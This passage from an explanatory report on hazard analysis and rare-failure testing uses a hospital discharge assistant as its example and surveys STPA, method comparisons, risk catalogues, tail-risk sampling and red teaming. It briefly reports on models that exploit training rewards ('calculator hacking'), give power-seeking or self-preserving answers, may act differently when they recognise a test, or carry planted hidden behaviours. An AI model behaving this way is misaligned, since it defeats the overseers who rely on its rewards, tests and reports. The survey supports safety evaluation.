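*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from the commands that control a system. Leveson developed it because she thinks the older tools assume that accidents begin when a component fails or conditions deviate from the plan. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she argues that software seldom fails in this sense, but instead does what its developers intended, which turns out to be unsafe where people use it. She therefore treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a person or a program, issues commands based on its model of the current situation, which feedback is supposed to keep up to date.

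For the hospital, the team would draw a diagram of who controls whom. The assistant proposes an order to the clinician, who approves, changes or rejects it. The pharmacy dispenses what the clinician approved. Test results and notes come back as feedback. Above them, the developer issues updates to the model, and the managers decide on staffing and training. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous if the controller didn't give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or not long enough. Here, the analyst would examine the command "propose a medication order".

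Suppose the assistant proposes no order. This is harmless for a patient who needs no medicine, so the analyst has to say when it would be unsafe. A patient who has taken a blood thinner for years may have a stroke without it. The assistant could leave the drug out if it is mentioned only in a scanned letter from the family doctor. The clinician could easily overlook the gap, because a missing order is harder to notice than a wrong one.

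A proposal can also be wrong in any of the order's six entries. The kidney overdose is one example. Another is a blood thinner order in which every entry looks normal, written for a patient who has a bleeding ulcer and should not be given a blood thinner at all.

Timing and sequence give several more cases. If the assistant proposes an order before the morning's kidney test comes back, the dose may fit the record at that moment but be wrong an hour later. If it proposes the order too late, the patient may already be at home taking the old tablets. When a patient changes from one blood thinner to another, the assistant might propose the new drug before anyone has cancelled the old one, and the pharmacy might dispense both.

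The question about duration suits commands that continue for a while, such as pressing a brake. Of the 14 commands and events that Sulaman and colleagues examined in a car's collision avoidance system, only the warning to the driver could stop too soon. A proposed order also lasts, in a sense, because it stays on the clinician's screen. If it is left there overnight while the patient gets worse, the clinician may approve an order that is no longer right. If it closes while the clinician is still editing, the software might save only half of the changes. A course of tablets that is too long belongs with the wrong proposals, because the length of the course is one of the six entries.

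The analyst then turns each unsafe proposal into a constraint on the system:

| Unsafe proposal | Constraint |
|---|---|
| No order for a medicine the patient must continue | The draft must list every medicine taken before admission as continued, changed or stopped |
| A dose too high for the patient's kidneys | The assistant must not propose such a dose without a kidney result from this hospital stay |
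| A new blood thinner while the old order is still active | The pharmacy must not dispense either drug until a clinician has cancelled one |
| An old draft still on the screen | The draft must expire when a new test result arrives |

Finally, the analyst looks for ways the system could break each constraint. Dobbe lists four things a controller needs, which are useful prompts for this step: a goal that includes the safety constraint, the ability to act, a way to observe the system's state, and a model of how the system behaves. The assistant may have had instructions to use only recent results and the ability to hold back an order, but it couldn't observe the new result in the scanned page and had no sign that a newer result existed.

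The diagram can also reveal the problem with the pharmacist. Tracing the pharmacist's kidney results to their source leads to the same document reader that supplies the assistant. FMEA could reveal this too, if someone followed the effects of the reader's failure far enough, but STPA requires the analyst to draw the feedback.

### Experiments comparing the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Over three sessions, the groups analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warnings. Each group used each method once, and each method was used once on each system. The students had two hours of training in a method and then up to two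 hours for the analysis. Each group handed in one list of safety requirements.

| Method | Mean "recall" | Mean coverage of types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |

"Recall" here means the number of requirements a group reported, divided by the total reported with all three methods. Coverage is the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. STPA scored highest on both measures. It also took longer, but the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since it took 23 per cent longer than FMEA and its average recall was 36 per cent higher.

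These numbers don't measure how complete any of the methods is, because nobody knew the true number of requirements and the researchers could only compare the groups with one another. The three recalls also add up to exactly 1, so either no two groups ever reported the same requirement for a system, or the total counted shared requirements more than once. In the second case, three groups with identical and perfect lists would each have scored 0.33. The coverage of types is more informative, but the researchers took part of their classification from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured her method. The experiment is some evidence that STPA helps beginners think of more requirements and more kinds of them, but it produced only nine lists, all by students with little experience of safety analysis.

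In a study by Sulaman and colleagues, experienced people applied FMEA and STPA to the same system, which warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One used STPA and identified 22 hazards. Another, who hadn't seen those results, used FMEA and identified 21. The two lists together contained 30 distinct hazards, so each list lacked more than a quarter of them. The paper's table of matches shows 11 hazards on both lists, 11 only on the STPA list and 8 only on the FMEA list. (The text gives nine for STPA alone, apparently because two STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards.)

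The FMEA list included failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, and the attacker posing as a measuring device, while the STPA list included unnecessary braking, a natural answer to the question of what happens if the brake command comes at the wrong moment. But a different person used each method, so some of the differences may come from the people. Neither list had a hazard that the researchers classified as human error. They suggest that the system involves little human input, though it warns a driver and waits for a response.

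### Comparing the lists with accidents

Another way to test a hazard analysis is to compare it with actual accidents. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies of this kind commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) found about the same figure. Suokas and Pyy collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a database. For each contributing cause, they judged whether a plant-wide analysis would have identified it. They considered HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods, one for human errors and one for management failures.

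The overall figure was 55 per cent, with 66 per cent for causes in the physical equipment, 49 per cent for human causes and 33 per cent for causes in management and information. The discharge assistant has no pipes or valves, so most of its problems would fall into the last two categories. Misdiagnosis of the state of the process was one of the hardest causes to identify, and the assistant made this kind of error when it relied on last month's kidney result.

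But these figures are biased in both directions. Suokas and Pyy already knew what had happened when they judged what an analysis would have found, which could make a cause look easier to foresee than it was. On the other hand, a collection of accidents overrepresents hazards that are hard to foresee, because hazards that engineers foresee and remove don't cause accidents. An analysis could therefore identify well over half of all hazards and still do badly on this test.

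Studies of major accidents can't show how often hazard identification fails, because they leave out the analyses that succeeded. *Hazard identification planning for success*, in The Chemical Engineer, cites a study of the 100 largest losses in the onshore oil, gas and petrochemical industries between 1996 and 2015. Excluding failures of mechanical integrity, almost 60 per cent of these losses involved weak hazard identification.

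Accident reports are better at showing what kind of mistake people made. Park (2017), in *Data-Based Semi-Automatic Hazard Identification for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*, describes how Kaszniak sorted 21 investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. In nine cases the company had done no hazard analysis. In eight, the analysis hadn't taken account of lessons from earlier incidents, and in only four had it missed a credible scenario. But MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, counts every factor that contributed to each of the same accidents and finds that the most common was failure to identify a credible cause. By Park's account, however, the main problem in 17 of the 21 cases was that the company had done no analysis or had overlooked lessons from earlier incidents. A hospital can avoid many such failures by doing the analysis and reading the reports of its own past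 medication errors.

MacGregor also compared HAZOP reviews of real oil and gas facilities with results from another method, in which an analyst follows the flow through the plant and lists the failures in advance. The HAZOP team for the first facility listed 58 different causes of trouble, compared with 93 from the other method. For the second facility, the numbers were 67 and 119. In the first review, the HAZOP team listed 23 causes in the opening section, compared with 24 from the other method, but only 2 in the last section, compared with 10. MacGregor suspects that the team was tired or running out of time.

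He is a consultant who argues for the other method, and he filled in its lists for these two facilities from drawings, without a team. The causes on a longer list also aren't necessarily more dangerous. At the first facility, the HAZOP team hadn't considered any failures that affect the whole system, such as a loss of power, but it did name five causes that couldn't be found in the drawings, including problems with where the equipment stood and how people maintained it. Only staff from the site could have known about these, just as only the ward staff know their shorthand for doses.

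### Whether a system view can be complete

Some writers think that the gaps come from examining parts separately and that a method covering the whole system can close them. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, state that HAZOP and FMEA don't guarantee completeness, and that only a system approach can provide it for plant, people and procedures. Pasman and Rogers credit Leveson with showing that identifying every possible mishap requires considering the system as a whole.

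Pasman and Rogers argue convincingly that finding every hazard requires considering the whole system. An analyst who never considers the clinician, for example, can't find the hazards that involve the clinician. But considering the whole system doesn't guarantee that the analyst will find every hazard.

A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in its content, timing or duration. STPA's four questions cover these cases, and it is hard to think of an unsafe command that falls outside them. For a fixed diagram, the method therefore comes close to class-level completeness, much as the six entries do for the medication order.

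This method can miss a hazard if the diagram is incomplete or the analyst overlooks the circumstances that make a command unsafe. If nurses start using the assistant to answer patients' questions, the diagram has no arrow for that use, so the analyst will never ask the four questions about it. For each question, the analyst also has to imagine when the command would be unsafe. The question about wrong proposals covers a patient with a bleeding ulcer, but only someone with medical knowledge would think of the ulcer.

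Studies that compare STPA with other methods also don't show that it finds every hazard. Sulaman and colleagues describe an earlier study of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, in which analysts using STPA identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official documents. That is a success for STPA, but it doesn't show that the analysts' own list was complete. In Sulaman and colleagues' own comparison, the STPA list lacked 8 of the 30 hazards. They also point out that the people who compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had often helped to develop STPA. In 2014 Teikari asked for more independent experience with the method, and in 2026 Leveson herself writes that scientific evaluations and comparisons "are beginning".

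Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, sets a more achievable standard, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. For the discharge assistant, the team could state that it has examined all six entries of the order and every command in the diagram, but has not yet examined letters in other languages or what happens when the record system is down.

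### Hazard analysis for AI, and with it

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI cases, which involved linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative model. They asked whether the systems' opacity and uncertainty about their capabilities would force large changes to the method. They concluded that the main steps carry over with a few adaptations, which they published as a guideline. Their version covers the development process as well as the finished product, so people who choose training data or approve a release also count as controllers. For the discharge assistant, "release a model update" would be a command to examine with the four questions. Releasing an update on a holiday weekend, when no pharmacist has time to check the new drafts, would be an example of bad timing. The three analyses were done by the people adapting the method,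 and they show that it is usable for AI but can't show how many hazards it misses.

Such analyses take time and expertise, and many software teams are short of both. Engineers have tried to automate the analyses since the 1980s. Pasman and Rogers review about twenty years of attempts to automate HAZOP, most of which combined a model of the plant with a set of rules. People judged only about 10 to 30 per cent of one system's scenarios to be correct and useful, though the developers of other systems reported much better results.

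Language models need no hand-written rules for each industry. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that a model carry out parts of a modified STPA while people review the critical steps. In its worked example, many problems that look unforeseeable turn out to be foreseeable. This position paper argues for the method but does not measure how many hazards the model finds. An earlier case study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi and colleagues, 2023), applied STPA with ChatGPT to an emergency braking system and to the management of electricity demand. ChatGPT's answers were too unreliable without human involvement, but with careful design, ChatGPT and people together could do better than human experts. Models have improved greatly since then, so the warning about reliability may be out of date.

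More recent work aims to make language models' hazard analyses easier to trust. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes an STPA in which the language model both performs and validates the analysis. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) grounds the model's help with medical device safety in evidence, which would let a hospital see where a suggested hazard came from.

To test how well a model identifies hazards, someone has to count how many of the experts' hazards it finds and judge each of its other suggestions. Suppose experts have listed 40 hazards for the discharge assistant, and a model suggests 100, of which 30 match. The model has found 75 per cent of the experts' list. That figure would be the same whether the other 70 suggestions included ten real hazards that the experts missed or were all nonsense that took a pharmacist two days to sort through. The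 test also has to use a new system, because the model may have seen the published analysis of a familiar example during training.

A hospital can use a model to list hazards without settling these questions. The model can apply every guide word to every function without fatigue, which should help with the kind of decline MacGregor saw towards the end of a review. People who know the ward can then remove the nonsensical entries and add hazards the model missed because it lacked local information.

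### Checking the list against catalogues

A catalogue lists hazards or risks that other people have already identified. The largest for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. They extracted 777 risks from the 43 existing AI risk frameworks they found. They sorted the risks into seven domains, such as privacy and security, misinformation, and human-computer interaction, with 23 subdomains. A second classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after release. A 2025 update expanded the repository to more than 1,600 risks and added a subdomain for risks that arise when several AI agents interact.

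The individual frameworks were far from complete. In the 2024 analysis, the average framework mentioned 34 per cent of the 23 subdomains, and even the broadest covered only about 70 per cent. Fewer than half discussed human-computer interaction, a domain that includes people relying too much on an AI system. A hospital that used a single framework as its checklist could easily have had no entry for the clinician who stops reading drafts carefully.

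Other catalogues are closer to engineering practice. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) compiles a list of AI hazards from the literature and describes a process for using it during development, in which the team assesses each hazard and documents its response. The paper uses "hazard" for the root causes of risks, so its entries are causes of events such as a wrong dose. Unrepresentative training data, for instance, would be one such cause. Such a list therefore helps mostly with the search for causes.

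*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI an approach that engineers use for nuclear plants. Its framework classifies aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors ask how each aspect could lead to harm, trace the paths from that harm to effects on society, and estimate ranges for likelihood and severity, recording their evidence and assumptions. The framework is designed for general-purpose AI and very large harms, so a hospital would find much of it too broad, but asking about each aspect can still be useful. The assistant's job is to write letters and orders, but the model inside it can also write convincing medical advice, so a team that asks about capabilities might foresee the nurses' messages.

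A team should probably make its own list before it opens a catalogue. The leaders of MacGregor's HAZOP reviews followed common practice and entered no causes in advance, to avoid steering the team. He prefers to fill in the causes beforehand, which saves time and produced longer lists. The hospital can get a longer list without steering the ward staff if they first say what worries them and then go through the catalogue.

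The team also has to work out what each catalogue entry would look like in a discharge letter or a medication order. The repository has a subdomain for AI systems that lack capability or robustness, and the overdose would fit there. But a team could tick this entry after a short discussion of accuracy without mentioning kidneys, because entries at this level of detail are almost as broad as "the assistant does something harmful".

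### Why catalogues can share an omission

Forty-three frameworks may seem too many to overlook anything important. If each had a 34 per cent chance of mentioning a given type of risk, and if they were independent, the chance that all of them would miss it would be

0.66⁴³ ≈ 0.00000002

or about 2 in 100 million. But people who write frameworks read earlier ones, cite many of the same papers and hear about the same widely reported incidents. If the 43 frameworks contained only as much independent thinking as three, the chance would be 0.66³, or about 29 per cent. The true number of independent sources is unknown, and it probably differs from one kind of risk to another.

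Even the 34 per cent is probably too high. It is a share of subdomains that Slattery and colleagues built from the frameworks themselves, so a type of risk that every framework omitted can't appear in the repository or lower the percentage. Estimating omissions by comparing two teams' lists would be distorted in the same way if both teams had read the repository.

Some hazards are likely to be missing from every published catalogue because nobody who knows about them writes papers. Examples are the ward's shorthand for doses and a workaround that the night staff invented when the record system was slow. Official lists are also limited. The EU's specified risks for general-purpose models, for example, deal with very large harms. A language model that suggests hazards was presumably trained on many of the same publications, so its agreement with a catalogue is weak evidence that nothing is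 missing.

To find hazards that all the catalogues omit, a team needs sources independent of them. The hospital could ask the night pharmacist which orders she had to correct this month, read family doctors' complaints about discharge letters, and watch a clinician approve drafts at the end of a shift.

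## Testing for rare failures

Once a hazard is on the list, the developer will want to know how often it occurs. Running the discharge assistant many times and counting the failures works well for common hazards, but one that occurs once in 10,000 orders may never turn up in the tests. If no failures appear, the developer has to work out how strong the evidence is that the hazard is rare.

### The rule of three

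Suppose the developer runs the assistant on 3,000 patient records, a pharmacist checks every order, and no order has a wrong dose. Let p be the probability of a wrong dose in a single order. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this probability to 5 per cent:

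(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if 3,000 tests produce no wrong doses, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one order in 1,000 has a wrong dose. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 tests would all be free of wrong doses less than 5 per cent of the time.

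A system that passes 3,000 tests could still fail once in every 1,000 uses. At that rate, a hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would have a wrong dose about every 20 days, and a service that people use a million times a day would have about 1,000 failures a day.

Drug regulators apply the rule of three when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives an exact version for very small trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 20 patients, the exact version gives an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the side effect's rate, while the rule of three gives 15 per cent. On its alignment blog, OpenAI applies the same arithmetic to language models, calculating that a behaviour with a true rate of about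 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

The rule is only as good as the tests. If the developer runs ten records 300 times each, there are 3,000 results but only ten patients, and the assistant may fail on an eleventh. If the records come from a ward where every test result is typed, the clean run is no evidence about scanned pages. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before they believe a report that there was none. If the pharmacist notices only a fraction d of the wrong doses, the limit becomes

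p ≈ 3/(dn)

so a pharmacist who notices half of them doubles it, to one order in 500.

A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n. The developer would presumably fix the cause, but the fix would change the system, so strictly speaking the testing would have to start again.

### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to computers that fly aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

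They then considered two ways around the problem. The first uses the history of repairs. Programmers test a program until it fails, fix the fault and keep testing, and the failures become rarer. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this history and extends the curve. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

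The second approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The hospital has the same problem when the pharmacist and the assistant both rely on last month's kidney result. To show that joint failures are rare enough, someone would have to measure their rate directly, which again takes too long.

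Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that seldom receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. The discharge assistant is much closer to this case than to an aircraft. To show that dangerous overdoses occur less than once in ten years, or once in 182,500 orders, the hospital would need about 550,000 tests with no dangerous overdose. If a draft takes ten seconds, 100 copies of the assistant can produce all the drafts in less than a day.

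Checking them takes much longer. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each order would need more than 25 years of full-time work. A conventional program could check the doses faster if it had the correct kidney results, but it could not check the letters. The hospital would also need records for 550,000 patients, and it takes 30 years to discharge that many.

Other specialists in software reliability broadly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He demonstrates a meaningful case in which reliability can be measured, but doubts that measuring it will be practical in every case. The hospital can therefore use testing to show that the assistant gets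 fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong, and perhaps fewer than one in 100,000, but not fewer than one in a billion.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting passes and failures discards some information. The assistant might draft a wrong dose once in 1,000 attempts for one patient and once in a billion for another. If the developer tests one draft for each patient, both will almost certainly pass.

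In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a model's answer to it shows some specified behaviour. To estimate it for a patient record, the developer could generate thousands of drafts from that record and count how many give a wrong dose. The highest elicitation probabilities matter most, because a large deployment will include queries more likely to produce the behaviour than any in the test.

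Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. In practice, −log Q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With invented figures for the hospital:

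| Number of records | −log₁₀ Q | Chance of a wrong dose for the worst record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

Each value in the second column is three quarters of the one above it. The developer may not have seen a single wrong dose in its tests on 1,000 records, but can forecast that a group of 100,000 patients will include one for whom the assistant gets the dose wrong about once in 50 drafts.

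To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a separate test, they looked for system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) that would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate.

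The forecasts could be far off. Across all the settings for the worst misuse query, including some with only 100 test queries, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in percentage points was below two. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident.

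To save compute, the researchers in most of the experiments also calculated the probability of one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, instead of sampling thousands of answers to every query. But a model can convey the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 per cent of cases.

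The researchers assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. But people who want to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for it. If the hospital opens a ward where doctors write doses in an unfamiliar shorthand, a forecast based on the old wards no longer applies. The researchers also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they needed to check the answers, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries.

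### Asking 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the sampling that Jones and colleagues had mostly avoided. The researchers put 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test to five models 10,000 times each, without adding any tricks to get round the models' training. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. For comparison, they also took one answer from each model with randomness switched off, so that it always picked the most likely next word.

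| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. The model looked exactly as safe as Qwen2.5-7B with one attempt, but did worse with 10,000.

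These percentages are shares of requests, so a request counts in the last column even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were refusals. Rare mistakes by the judge can also inflate that column. If it wrongly called one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, about 63 per cent of requests would end up there without any real harm. False alarms were evidently rarer than that for Olmo-3-7B, which reached only 17.9 per cent with the same judge, but the judge may make more mistakes with other models' answers. All five models are small by current standards, so the figures can't be applied to the strongest ones. They do show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests on which a model sometimes fails.

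Making 10,000 drafts for every record is slow, and *importance sampling* can reduce the work. The tester draws samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the assistant gets the dose wrong in one draft in 10,000 for some record. In 500 drafts the developer will probably see no errors. An altered version gets it wrong in one draft in ten, so 500 drafts contain about 50 errors. If each of those wrong drafts is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original, each counts as a thousandth of an error:

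(50 × 0.001) / 500 = 0.0001

which is the right answer. In general, each harmful answer x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one.

Angell and colleagues made their altered versions by shifting the models' internal activity towards compliance. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internal settings, which a hospital that rents a model usually doesn't have. The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it produces many doses that are too high but hardly any that are too low, a short run can miss the low ones. Researchers have proposed many ways to sample rare behaviours, but as *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out, they had not been compared in equivalent settings.

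Rewording a request could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from less than one in a million to 19 per cent with the worst of the 25 versions. Testing one phrasing thoroughly is therefore a poor guide to the others. From estimates for 30 per cent of the rephrased requests, the researchers could predict the worst case among the remaining 70 per cent quite well. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the larger group had another version of it in the smaller one. Real users will also make requests that are not rephrasings of anything in the test.

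### Making the tests resemble real use

In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that an AI system will do worse in real use than in testing, because any set of test data leaves out part of the world. Developers can reduce this gap by testing on cases from real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. Using real conversations makes it harder for the new model to recognise that it is being tested, and recognising a test could change its behaviour. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After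 release, the researchers measured how often each kind occurred in real use.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. However, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in the training rewards. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated software tools and the real ones, rather than to changes in what users asked.

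The hospital could replay last year's discharges through a new version of the assistant. The replay would need to include the scanned pages and drug lookups, since a test that gives the model clean text would miss the unread kidney result.

### Red teaming as a search

In *red teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition for AI: "structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems". For the discharge assistant, a tester might put two contradictory kidney results in a record, or hide an allergy on page 90. Testers concentrate on cases they expect to go wrong, so in an afternoon they can find a failure that random testing would take years to reach.

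Nobody can turn the results of a deliberate search for failures into a failure rate. If 30 of 100 hostile records produce a wrong dose, this doesn't mean that 30 per cent of patients will get one, because the tester chose the records. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to combine a search with a probability estimate. Their method moves towards worse behaviour in steps and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long answer, then one in 100 produces a very long answer. With as few as 200 tests, they could estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built with another model, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

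A red team's findings depend on what it is told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 ways, gave them to an AI attacker, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions.

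Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit the harms testers can find in an exercise. Their simulations are only indirect evidence, because they measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many kinds of harm the attacks revealed. The conclusion is still plausible. In the hospital, a tester told to look for wrong doses would try cases with unusual kidney function or units, but might never check whether the letter contains another patient's history.

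Different testers also find different faults, and so can the same tester when it repeats a search. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), AI models searched software for security faults in 24 configurations, each of which ran twice. Depending on the configuration, 35 to 83 per cent of the faults found in either run were found in both, so a single run found, on average, 68 to 91 per cent of the pair's total. All the runs together found 265 faults. The best configuration found only 160 of these in its two runs, and 38 of the 265 were found by only one model.

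This is a good reason to use several testers and run each more than once. The total number of faults is unknown, so even the 160 may be a smaller share of them than it seems. Security faults in code are also easier to confirm than errors in a discharge letter, and the overlap between testers could be quite different in a hospital.

Automated testers can try far more cases than people can, but they lack the understanding of context needed to identify real-world harms, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). Human teams can lack it too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports on interviews with 22 people who work on red teaming, none of whom had done that work with experts from outside computer science. The hospital's team should include a pharmacist. It should also attack the whole system, including the document reader, because *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*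 points out that many red teams test only the model.

### Looking for something nobody has named

A tester can also start without a particular failure in mind. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator then questioned each model and tried to work out what was wrong with it. The investigator sometimes succeeded, but how much its tools helped varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. The researchers had planted every behaviour, so the results may not carry over to faults that arise by accident.

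Williams and colleagues included a similar search in their simulation. Before they measured the 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, an automated auditor read the new model's answers and looked for unfamiliar ones. They report that this search would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Their threshold for detecting a new behaviour was about 0.003 per cent of conversations, so in a million conversations a day, a behaviour could occur about 30 times without being detected.

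Forecasting can't replace this search, because someone must first define what to measure. Jones and colleagues had to specify the dangerous sentence, Angell and colleagues needed a judge of harmful answers, and Eshra and colleagues needed a measure of length. Nobody could forecast calculator hacking until someone had described it and written instructions for recognising it. In the hospital, a program that compares doses with kidney results could check a million drafts and give an excellent estimate of the overdose rate, but it would not detect another patient's history in a letter.

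A pharmacist who reads whole drafts and objects to anything harmful can catch harms that nobody had listed. If she reads 3,000 drafts and finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the combined rate of all the harms she would have recognised. This limit doesn't identify the harms or show how many kinds there are, which takes a different calculation to estimate. It also excludes harms that she can't see on the page, such as leaks of patient details during drug lookups.

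## Estimating how many hazards were missed

To estimate how many hazards are missing from a list, engineers have borrowed methods that ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, or how many beetle species live in a forest, after catching only some of them. One method compares the lists of two teams, and another uses a log of how often each type of fault has occurred.

### Two teams and their overlap

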